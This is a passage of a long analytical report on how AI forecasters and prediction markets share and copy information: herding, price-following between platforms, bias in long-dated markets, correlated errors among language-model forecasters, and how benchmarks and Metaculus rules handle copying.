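To study recovery, Smart and colleagues gave the whale 30% of the money and tried herding weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Small and moderate weights had little effect on how fast the price recovered. At a weight of 1, the price oscillated and the error faded more slowly. The abstract sounds more alarming than these results because it mentions only that herding makes distortions larger and longer.

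Moderate herding does so little damage partly because it can also reduce traders' errors. Suppose traders base each new estimate 30% on their previous valuation and 70% on a new signal. A trader who was 10 points too high will on average still be 3 points too high in the next round if she ignores the price. If she gives the price half the weight and it is correct, she will on average be only 1.5 points too high. But if she was right and the price is 10 points too high, giving it half the weight will on average make her 5 points too high.

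With a weight of 1, everyone ignores their own signal and values the contract at the previous round's price. They all buy if the price has fallen since then and sell if it has risen, which is why the price swings back and forth.

Recovery is easier in the model than it often is in reality, because every trader gets a new signal of the truth in every round, with an error independent of everyone else's. This simplification is reasonable for the last weeks of an election campaign, when new polls appear daily. On a question that resolves in ten years, traders may wait months for useful evidence and then all get it from the same article, so their errors would not be independent.

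### Copying between platforms

Several platforms often run markets on the same event, and traders can profit when the prices differ. Suppose a well-informed person buys yes on one platform and raises its price from 50 to 56 cents, while the price on a second platform stays at 50. A trader can now buy yes on the second platform for 50 cents and no on the first for 44. She pays 94 cents in total and will receive $1 whatever happens, so if the fees are small she has a nearly certain profit. As people make these trades, the prices converge.

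A market maker on the second platform can use a program that tracks the first platform's price and raises its own quote to 56 cents within moments, before anyone has traded on the second platform. If a market maker on a third platform does the same, a reader sees three markets agreeing on 56%, though only one person has supplied new information. An AI forecaster that looks up one of these prices may then repeat it, adding a fourth forecast based on the same information.

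When three platforms' prices match because of copying, averaging them is no better than reading one. Copying can still make each platform more accurate, especially a small one that follows a larger, better-informed market.

Programs can easily follow prices in this way because Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi both publish their current offers in machine-readable form. Kalshi also rewards firms for keeping offers available. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, describes how researchers could measure the effects. They could compare prices for equivalent contracts on different platforms, after adjusting for fees and differences in settlement rules, and record how quickly quotes in related markets move together after public news. Dalen tested the method only on artificial data, so the results don't measure how much copying happens on the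 real platforms.

Even with real data, prices that move together wouldn't prove copying. If an official inflation figure comes out at 8.30 and prices in two markets jump a second later, traders in both may have reacted to the figure. Random trades like Rasooly and Rozzi's would provide a better test because they contain no news about the event. If the price on another platform consistently moved after such trades, somebody there must have been following the price on the first platform.

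Automated trading could also discourage people who bring independent information. Dalen warns that it may make trading cheaper on average but give slower traders worse prices just when news arrives. Someone who spends an evening reading court documents might then find that programs have already changed their quotes in response to somebody else's trade. If enough such traders give up, prices may adjust faster to news but reflect less independent research.

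### Why distant markets get the least correction

Traders have reason to correct a pricing mistake only if doing so pays better than other uses of their money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true probability is 60%. A buyer can expect to gain 10 cents, which is an excellent return if the market resolves tomorrow. Over five years, though, the same 50 cents would earn almost 11 cents in a bond paying 4% a year, with far less risk.

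We can work out how large an error can survive. Let *G* be the amount that $1 invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the market resolves. Suppose everyone believes that the true probability is *q*, nobody minds risk, and everyone plans to hold their contracts to the end. At a price of *p*, buying yes is worthwhile only if *q* > *pG*, and buying no only if 1 − *q* > (1 − *p*)*G*. Nobody therefore has a reason to buy either when:

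*q*/*G* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*)/*G*

The table shows these ranges if the alternative investment earns 4% a year and the platform pays no interest.

| Years until the market resolves | Prices nobody would correct if all believe 10% | If all believe 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% to 13.5% | 48% to 52% |
| 5 | 8.2% to 26% | 41% to 59% |
| 10 | 6.8% to 39% | 34% to 66% |

The range around 10% extends much further upward than downward. Betting against an unlikely event means tying up most of a dollar for years to gain a few cents, while betting on it costs little. Long-dated prices should therefore be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found this pattern in 2013 across 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before the event but significantly biased further out.

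Traders can sell a contract before it resolves. Someone who buys at 50 cents could sell at 60 next month if other traders come to agree with her. If she plans to sell early, she is betting on what they will think next month, so she may do better by predicting their opinions than by learning about the event.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024 and Polymarket in 2025. This should make long-running markets more accurate, since traders no longer give up all the interest they could have earned elsewhere. In Maresca's simulation, which used language models as traders, interest removed about 83% of the accuracy lost by extending a market from four days to two years. Without interest, the loss was only 0.72 percentage points, compared with roughly 5 to 11 points in the Intrade data. One possible reason is that Maresca gave the simulated traders the same information at both horizons,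 whereas real traders usually know less about distant events.

Interest also doesn't solve the problem for everyone. The platforms pay about as much as a good savings account, so someone who would otherwise own shares may still expect to do worse by trading. The platforms also calculate interest on a position's current value, so if a trader spends $500 on contracts and their price halves, she earns interest on only $250, even if her forecast eventually proves right.

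Markets on advanced AI often have distant resolution dates. Rasooly and Rozzi included many questions about AI in their sample but left out any market due to resolve after 2025, partly because they thought very long markets might be easier to manipulate. Their results may therefore understate how long a random push to the price would last in a market on what AI will be able to do by 2036. If such a contract cost 35 cents and paid no interest, then even if every trader put the chance at 10%, they would expect to earn more from a ten-year bond than from betting against the contract.

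## How alike the errors of AI forecasters are, and why

AI forecasters can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers, because they may have learned from the same text and read the same news, much as the car analysts all relied on one faulty trade report. Someone who gets similar answers from three such models may learn little more than she would from one.

Similar forecasts limit the value of a crowd only if their errors are correlated, meaning that the models go too high on the same questions and too low on the same questions. Accurate forecasters should give high probabilities to the same events, and so have highly correlated forecasts, because they are all trying to match the same true chances.

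### Similar forecasts and similar mistakes

Suppose the true chances of a set of events have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and two models estimate them with independent errors of about 6 points each. The variance of each model's forecasts is 25² + 6² = 661, of which 625 comes from the true chances and is shared by both models. Their forecasts therefore have a correlation of 625/661, or about 0.95, even though their errors are uncorrelated.

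The two correlations are still connected. Both models face the same outcome, so the difference between their forecasts is also the difference between their errors. Suppose both have a Brier score of *B*, and call the average squared difference between their forecasts *D*. Squaring the difference between the errors and averaging it gives *D* = 2*B* − 2*C*, where *C* is the average product of the two errors. If the errors average zero, their correlation is *C*/*B*, so:

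correlation of errors = 1 − *D*/(2*B*)

If two models each have a Brier score of 0.16 and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.97. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the correlation is 0.875. Among equally accurate models, then, those whose forecasts differ most have the least correlated errors. This doesn't hold when accuracy varies, because lower accuracy can also make a model's forecasts differ from the others'.

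An error correlation can be high just because the forecasters hardly vary their answers. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily buy-or-sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all chose "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while Zhang calculates that independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

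But three people who always say "buy" are right together when a price rises and wrong together when it falls, so their errors have a correlation of 1 whatever they know about the companies. Zhang's comparison also leaves out cases where a model preferred to hold, and much of the disagreement might have appeared there. The comparison is good evidence that the models share a habit of recommending purchases, but not that they misread particular companies in the same way.

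### What three older models got wrong together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured error correlations on more varied questions. Study 1 used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each received the title and background of every question. They had no search tools and had to reply with only a number.

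Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast and correlated the errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, about twice the community prediction's 0.084.

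Many of these events had happened before the companies trained the models, so some forecasts may have reflected outcomes in the training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

Using 0.77 in the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the three models would be equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18 independent ones. Spiro's paper gives about 1.3, but that is the upper limit, however many such models are used (1/0.77).

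Neither figure is corrected for outcome noise, the luck in the event itself that every forecaster shares. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters isn't either. The paper cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But if two people each had a Brier score of 0.12 on these Metaculus questions, misjudged them independently, and owed 0.084 of that score to luck, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.084/0.12, or 0.7, which is almost as high as the AI models' correlation.

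We can make a rough correction by using the human crowd's score as a ceiling on the luck. If the crowd made no use of hindsight, its Brier score of 0.084 consists of outcome noise plus its own misjudgment, so the noise can't be much more than 0.084. The calculation then goes as follows:

- The models' Brier scores average about 0.175. About 0.013 of this comes from their lean towards yes, which leaves an error variance of 0.162.
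- With a correlation of 0.77, two models share 0.77 × 0.162, or about 0.125.
- Subtracting luck of 0.084 leaves 0.041 of shared misjudgment, out of a total misjudgment variance of 0.162 − 0.084 = 0.078.
- The correlation between misjudgments is therefore 0.041/0.078, or about 0.53.

The same calculation without the 154 flagged questions gives about 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 would make the three models worth about 1.4 or 1.5 independent ones. This is our estimate, not Spiro's. If part of the crowd's score came from misjudgment rather than luck, the models' misjudgments were more alike than we estimate. If the crowd had seen later news than the models, more of the outcome was unpredictable for the models, and the true correlation could be lower. The calculation also assumes that the models' misjudgments were unrelated to luck, which is false where a model remembered the answer.

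A different task gives a similar range without any correction. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama resolve market questions after the event, when the outcome was no longer a matter of chance. The correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Some of that similarity must come from questions that were hard for any model, and deciding what has happened is a different skill from forecasting it.

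### Events the models can't remember

Memorization can make models look more independent than they are. If one model has memorized an outcome and another forecasts it, their errors differ, but that difference won't help with questions about next year. Spiro's filter removed only questions whose outcomes all three models seemed to have memorized, so it left in those that just one or two had memorized.

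*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared the errors of six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Four were Claude models, from versions 4.1 to 4.6, and two were older, smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. None could search. The paper correlated the models' squared errors, which measure how far a forecast missed but not in which direction.

| Pairs of models | Events resolved by the end of 2024 | Events resolved from mid-2025 |
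|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues think the models fell back on the same cautious guesses when they couldn't recall an answer. The rise was largest among the Claude models. A later starting date might have made it larger still, because some of the newer events happened before the most recent Claude model's training data ended.

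These figures also include luck, and they can't be compared directly with Spiro's because a correlation of squared errors is a different quantity. Comparing the rows with each other is more useful. Two models from the same company missed on the same questions more than two from different companies did, but switching companies removed only part of the similarity.

Even a large group can forecast badly if its members share a strong error. The plain average of Douven's 15 models, which also had no search, scored 0.313 on the 94 test questions, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging should have removed nearly all of them.

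### Current models with the same evidence

Most AI forecasters now search the web, so results without search may be a poor guide to how they behave in practice. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models released between June and September 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Starting on 14 September, the researchers recorded what search services returned for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, repeating the searches every two days until shortly before each event. They later gave all four models the same recorded results but hid market prices from them. By the time of the analysis, 144 of the questions had resolved.

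On the last forecast for each question, the models had Brier scores of 0.217, 0.218, 0.220 and 0.244. The average of their forecasts scored 0.219, no better than the best model. The market scored 0.176.

The four scores average about 0.225, so averaging the forecasts improved the score by only about 0.006. By the diversity prediction theorem, this gain equals the variance of the forecasts, so the models' forecasts were typically within about 8 percentage points of their average.

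We can again use the market's score as an upper limit on the part of a score that is due to luck. The individual models then have an average misjudgment of 0.225 − 0.176 = 0.049. If their misjudgments had been independent, averaging four forecasts would have reduced this to about 0.012. It fell only to 0.219 − 0.176 = 0.043, which implies a correlation of about 0.84 between the models' misjudgments. The same calculation with all the forecasts, including earlier ones, gives about 0.74.

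We also calculated these estimates ourselves, counting a shared lean towards yes or no as part of the correlation and assuming that the models could have known everything the traders knew. But the models saw only what one search service had found, while traders could look anywhere. Some of the shared misjudgment therefore came from information that all the models lacked, because the experiment gave them the same evidence.

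The four models' forecasts also differed less in the last days before an event than they had a week earlier, but their average was barely more accurate. Someone watching the forecasts converge might have become more confident in them without good reason.

### Agreement without an evident shared failure

The gap between the four models and the market came almost entirely from questions about subjects such as album sales, film reviews and awards. On ordinary sports bets, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. A larger football study also found very similar forecasts and no sign that they were bad.

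Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's World Cup before they were played. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each match, every model gave a probability for each possible result after 90 minutes (a win for either team or a draw). Across pairs of models, the correlation between their probabilities averaged 0.943.

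This is a correlation of forecasts, not of errors. Any competent forecaster would make Brazil a strong favourite against a much weaker team, so the forecasts should be highly correlated even if the errors are small and independent, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95.

The models were also accurate. The study's Brier score adds the squared errors for the three possible results, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. Gemini, with web search and two hours before kick-off, scored 0.497. The bookmakers' final odds, with their profit margin removed, scored 0.498. Bookmakers are hard to beat at football, so most of the remaining error was probably due to luck, and the models had little misjudgment that they could share.

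Averaging the forecasts of all seven models improved on the typical model by only 0.0047. With three possible results, a gain that small means the models' forecasts were usually within about 4 percentage points of their average. It doesn't show that the models shared a blind spot, because averaging also helps little when all the forecasts are already close to the right answer.

Gemini was the best of seven models, and picking the best one after seeing the results overstates its accuracy. A sample of 104 matches is also too small to reveal modest errors that the models shared with the bookmakers. Models with web search mentioned betting odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it, so they may have matched the bookmakers partly by reading their odds. But reading the odds can't explain all of their accuracy, since the average score a day before kick-off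 was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it.

### Which additional forecasts help

The easiest way to enlarge an AI crowd is to add copies of the same model. In the simulated markets of Begin and colleagues, copies of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a factual question was true. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40, while a single copy alone was right 70% of the time.

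When copies of Llama answered separately, with no market, the correlation between their errors was still 0.59, so watching the market price wasn't the main reason their errors were alike. The correlation was as high as 0.83 for copies of Mistral, another small model. Across four model families, the average was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2.

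Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, asked which models to combine when limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025 and gave every model the same research material. They chose from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained to forecast. Each combination could include up to three forecasts from the same model, which allowed 101 combinations.

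The best team had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. The losses from removing each model are in points of Metaculus' baseline score.

| Model removed | Loss compared with the best team |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
| Mantic's model | about 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 points |
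| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 points |

Grok ranked third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest model to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar probabilities that either could largely replace the other, while Grok's probabilities were further from theirs. All five models had similar scores, so by the formula above, a model whose forecasts differed more must have had less correlated errors.

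Aitchison and colleagues measured the distance between forecasts and didn't calculate error correlations directly. They also chose the best of the 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, and gave no confidence intervals. With 113 questions, Grok's lead of about one point over Mantic's model could easily be luck. They consider the ranking more reliable than the size of the differences, but even the ranking may not carry over to newer models. Even so, Metaculus reports that the highest-placed open-source bot in its spring 2026 tournament included Grok because of its low correlation with other models.

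Metaculus also used that tournament to test how many bots a team needs. It ranked the bots as it had when picking the top ten, then combined the top two, the top three and so on, and compared each team with the professionals. The best bot alone had a head-to-head score of −4.5. Teams of 2 to 10 bots scored about −2, with the team of four scoring highest. Beyond ten bots, scores fell as teams grew to about 50, then levelled off.

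We'd expect this if the bots' errors were highly correlated, because the first few members would then provide most of the benefit. But as in the summer tournament, the larger teams had weaker members, which could explain the decline instead. Metaculus also warns that the results for teams of up to ten are too noisy to rank. Comparing large and small teams of equally skilled bots would better show whether correlation or weak members caused the decline.

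### Common training text

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so models from different companies can learn the same mistaken beliefs or the same tendency to expect too much change. This would explain why they make similar mistakes even without search. Spiro also suggests that similar model designs and later training contribute, but Study 1 can't separate these causes.

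*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of such similarities. It examined results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On the other, with 349 models and questions that mostly had nine wrong answers, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

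Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. On the larger one, sharing a basic design added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern using another measure of similarity.

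A company's name is not always a good guide to a model's origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Jo and colleagues' objection that question difficulty can look like monoculture applies here too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This could partly explain the result for accurate models. They get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss may have a particularly convincing wrong answer.

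With real forecasts, luck creates a similar pattern. In the earlier example of outcome noise, the forecasters' misjudgments were independent, but their measured errors had a correlation of 0.75. If the forecasters improved until the variance of their misjudgments fell from 0.04 to 0.01, the correlation would rise to 0.12/0.13, or 0.92, because the part of their errors that differs would be smaller. So a rising error correlation among newer forecasters doesn't prove that they share more blind spots.

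### Common searches and instructions

Two AI forecasters with completely different training can make the same error if they read the same article. For example, Tao and colleagues describe a question about how many copies an album would sell in its first week. All four search services they tested returned projections of no more than 46,000. The market probability of more than 50,000 was 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Adding more models or switching search services wouldn't have helped, because the better information was in sales data outside the pages these services returned.

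Such gaps in information seem to matter more than poor reasoning. Tao and colleagues took forecasts that were much worse than the market's and used a model, given the outcomes, to diagnose the errors. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing public information as to misreading. This diagnosis is rough, because the model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of those being tested, and it might overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

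The models misread some evidence in the same way. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, which made the event very unlikely. Three of them still forecast a 43% to 60% chance, compared with 6% in the market.

The choice of search service made a large difference. Giving Gemini another service's results changed its Brier score by as much as 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027. Even with the same initial queries, about four-fifths of the web pages appeared in only one of the four services' results. Forecasters who use different search services may therefore bring in different evidence, an advantage they lose if they share a service, even if they use different models.

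Many bots share a news source. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in spring 2026 to compare language models, and the 12 best all used the news service AskNews. The outside bot that won the tournament used it too, along with other sources. Metaculus also gave its bots the same instructions, including a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are. This is sensible advice, but if it makes one bot underestimate the chance of a sudden change, it will probably do the same to the others.

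Listing the models in a crowd is therefore not enough to show how independent their forecasts are. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how much of their evidence the forecasters share.

### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. Many models then go through preference training, which adjusts them to favour whichever of two answers people, or another model, preferred. If this makes a model concentrate on one type of answer, its copies should make more similar mistakes.

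Begin and colleagues tested this with Tulu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI has published in versions from before and after preference training. They also used a pair of models from Princeton University that differed only in this step. Each model answered 50 factual questions several times by choosing between a true answer and a false one, and the researchers measured whether it made its mistakes on the same questions each time.

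| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% and 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% and 78% |
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% and 59% |

The Tulu results are more informative because the Princeton model was barely better than guessing before preference training, and random guesses produce unrelated errors. For the larger Tulu model, five copies would have been equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters before preference training and 1.25 after it. A further stage of training on problems with checkable answers made little difference to the smaller Tulu model.

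This is good evidence that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself. That isn't necessarily bad, since the larger Tulu model also became much more accurate. A single answer from it is better than before, though asking it five times helps less than it used to.

Copies of the same model also make similar errors partly because users keep the temperature low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the error correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, and their accuracy fell by only about 2 points. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.

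The experiment tested models much smaller than the leading ones, on factual questions rather than forecasts. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may produce unusually similar mistakes. They compared each model only with copies of itself before and after preference training. If one company's preferences push its model towards different answers from a competitor's, preference training could make each model more repetitive without making the two models more alike.

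## Copying between AI forecasters and human crowds

AI forecasters that search the web can find other people's forecasts as easily as news. If five of them see the same market price and move towards it, their forecasts become more alike, whatever models they run on. People also ask AI systems for forecasts and may submit the answers as their own. Either practice can make a forecaster more accurate. But someone who sees the same 70% forecast from a market and an AI forecaster may think they reached it independently, when one copied it from the other.

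### Why good scores reward following the price

Tao and colleagues hid market prices from the four models they tested. They then calculated how the models' average forecast would have scored if blended with the price. The table covers the last forecast on each question.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| 50% models' average, 50% market price | 0.189 |
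| 20% models' average, 80% market price | 0.179 |
| Market price alone | 0.176 |

The blend improves as the market's share grows, and the price alone is best. We can use these scores to estimate how much weight the models deserved. Call the price *m*, the models' average *p*, the outcome *y* and the weight on the models *w*. The blend's error is (*m* − *y*) + *w*(*p* − *m*). Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives:

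blend's Brier score = market's Brier score + 2*wA* + *w*²*D*

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the models and the price, and *A* is the average of (*m* − *y*)(*p* − *m*). The models can improve on the price only if *A* is negative, which means they tend to be above the price when it is too low and below it when it is too high. The scores in the table imply that *D* is about 0.034 and *A* about 0.0045. The models typically differed from the price by about 18 percentage points, but on average the differences were not in the direction of the outcome, so the best weight for the models was zero. The same calculation for all the forecasts, including earlier ones, gives a best weight of about 2%.

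With only 144 questions, a somewhat larger weight could still be right. But if a developer had shown a program the price and tuned the program for the best Brier score on these questions, it would have learned to submit forecasts very close to the price.

Tao and colleagues also found that the models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. The models can easily make up for this lower resolution by copying the market price.

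Early results from ForecastBench were similar. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, had Brier scores of about 0.122 on market questions when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. Superforecasters scored 0.096, so seeing the crowd's forecast closed about a third of the gap. Those models are now far out of date, but repeating the comparison with the systems that matched superforecasters in July 2026 would test Good Judgment's objection that these systems might be copying market prices.

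A model that sees a market price may move only partway toward it. When Tao and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash see prices and trade on them, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market and almost always stayed on the same side of the price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it would have scored better by copying the price. AI forecasters with ordinary search tools may also come across prices without looking for them. In the main experiment, the researchers withheld 6.5% of all search results because those results showed the market price for the question.

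Some benchmarks are designed not to reward copying. *Foresight Arena* describes one that subtracts a forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so anyone who repeats the market price gets zero. Forecasts stay sealed until the deadline, so competitors cannot copy one another, though they can all see the price. But a copier can still win if everyone else scores below zero. On the last forecasts in the table, even the best model would have scored −0.041 under this rule.

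The rule exposes copiers only if some competitors can beat the market, and it takes a long time to establish that any can. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01.

### What a crowd loses when AI forecasters copy it

AI forecasters that copy the market price lose the most information when the price is least accurate. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without seeing the price. Just after the markets opened, four of the models beat the price when they had web search. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% lower (better) than the market's. Just before closing, every model's score was at least 70% higher (worse) than the market's.

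The models also did relatively well when traders were unsure. Seven of the ten beat the market when prices were between 40% and 60%. Claude did better than the market 81% of the time when it disagreed with such a price by more than 20 points, but only 20% of the time when it disagreed that strongly with a price below 10% or above 90%. An AI forecaster that always copies the price would contribute nothing on new and uncertain questions, where its own research could help most.

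These comparisons probably make the models look better than they are. Lee and colleagues tested them on past events and relied on date filters to keep later information out of the search results. Tao and colleagues tried such filters on 60 settled questions and found that the search results still practically revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of them, depending on the search service. But search leaks can't explain the whole early advantage, because GPT-5.2 beat the opening prices by more without search than with it. The opening prices may also have been poor forecasts because few people had traded yet. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons.

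They also measured how similar the models' errors were to the market's, and found correlations from 0.19 to 0.41. These aren't comparable to the 0.77 between the models in Spiro's Study 1, because Lee and colleagues used absolute errors, which ignore direction. The luck that all forecasters share usually raises correlations between absolute errors less than it raises correlations between signed errors.

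A low correlation doesn't always indicate useful information. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation but was also one of the least accurate models, with a Brier score about 53% higher than the market's. Averaging two models' forecasts improved accuracy slightly, but no pair beat the market overall.

An AI forecaster that works independently can add information that it would miss by copying the market price. For example, one of Tao and colleagues' questions was whether a new release would get a Metascore (an average of critics' ratings) above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release, and all four models raised their forecasts sharply, while the market stayed below 50%. The Metascore did end up above 90.

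Developers can also make a program imitate the crowd without showing it the crowd's forecast. In a review of AI forecasting research, Metaculus (2026) describes an experiment that tuned GPT-4.1's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. In a live tournament in autumn 2025, the tuned version averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. The tuned version may have scored lower because some of the community predictions used for tuning were out of date.

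### What platforms allow

Metaculus hides human forecasts from bots when it compares the two, as it did with its professionals' forecasts in spring 2026. Its 2024 bot tournament series also included every question from the Quarterly Cup, a human tournament, and Metaculus gave bots these questions before it revealed the community prediction. This stops bots from copying Metaculus, but they can still look up the price if a prediction market covers the same event.

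Bots also forecast alongside people on the main site. Metaculus runs its own bots, based on all the major models, on most of its open questions. Outside developers can enter theirs in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular human tournament, though they can't win prizes there (Metaculus, 2026). One of Metaculus's own bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, placed 33rd in a field of more than 1,100 in the spring 2026 Cup.

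According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the community prediction leaves out bots by default, and a label in the sidebar identifies any question that includes them. A bot that resubmits the community prediction every day therefore doesn't normally hold the median in place, though it would if Metaculus counted its forecasts.

But this rule covers only accounts, not the information people use to make their forecasts. People in human tournaments may use AI, although the bot tournament forbids any human involvement in the forecasts. Metaculus's (2025) competition rules require only that the final forecast reflects the person's own decision and understanding. Someone who asks a chatbot about a question, finds its answer of 62% convincing and submits 62% has followed the rules. If fifty people do this with the same model, the community prediction will include fifty near-copies of one AI forecast, all counted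 as human.

### Looking for AI influence in the community prediction

Spiro's Study 2 tested whether human forecasts moved towards those of AI models after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It covered 179 Metaculus questions open before and after the launch. For each one, Spiro compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The models' forecasts came from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as in Study 1.

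The community predictions did tend to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models may both have been moving towards the truth. If the community prediction was 30%, the models said 80% and the event later happened, a rise to 35% could simply reflect news. Spiro therefore fitted an equation that separates the two:

change in community prediction = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier prediction) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier prediction)

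The last coefficient measures how much the models drew the community prediction towards their own forecasts, after allowing for movement towards the truth. Its standard error is 0.025 and its 95% interval is −0.027 to 0.073, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the models were 40 points above the community prediction, the estimate would imply that they raised it by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.9.

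This makes it unlikely that most Metaculus forecasters were copying such models by February 2023, but many could have been. For example, suppose the middle half of a crowd's forecasts spans 21 points, the average width in the earlier analysis of Metaculus data. If 12% of the forecasters switch to a figure 40 points above the median, and all forecasts count equally, the median rises by only about 2.7 points, which is within Spiro's interval.

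Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate of 0.023. With 179 questions, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.063, about 2.7 times that estimate. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, these figures imply that reliably detecting an effect of 0.023 would take about 1,300 questions, not the roughly 500 the paper suggests.

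The study has other limits that more questions wouldn't fix:

- It measured the community prediction only about two months after the launch, so it can't detect habits that people formed later.
- Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, from systems that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. ChatGPT may have given different answers at the time.
- Where the models remembered an outcome, their forecast and the outcome are nearly the same number, so the equation can't tell whether people were following one or the other.

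Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community predictions. That variance measures how much the medians differ from question to question, so it could have stayed the same even if forecasters had moved closer together on every question.

Study 3 looked for a pattern across subjects. If people were copying AI models, they should have begun to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models. The table shows how many percentage points too high the forecasts were on average, with negative numbers meaning they were too low.

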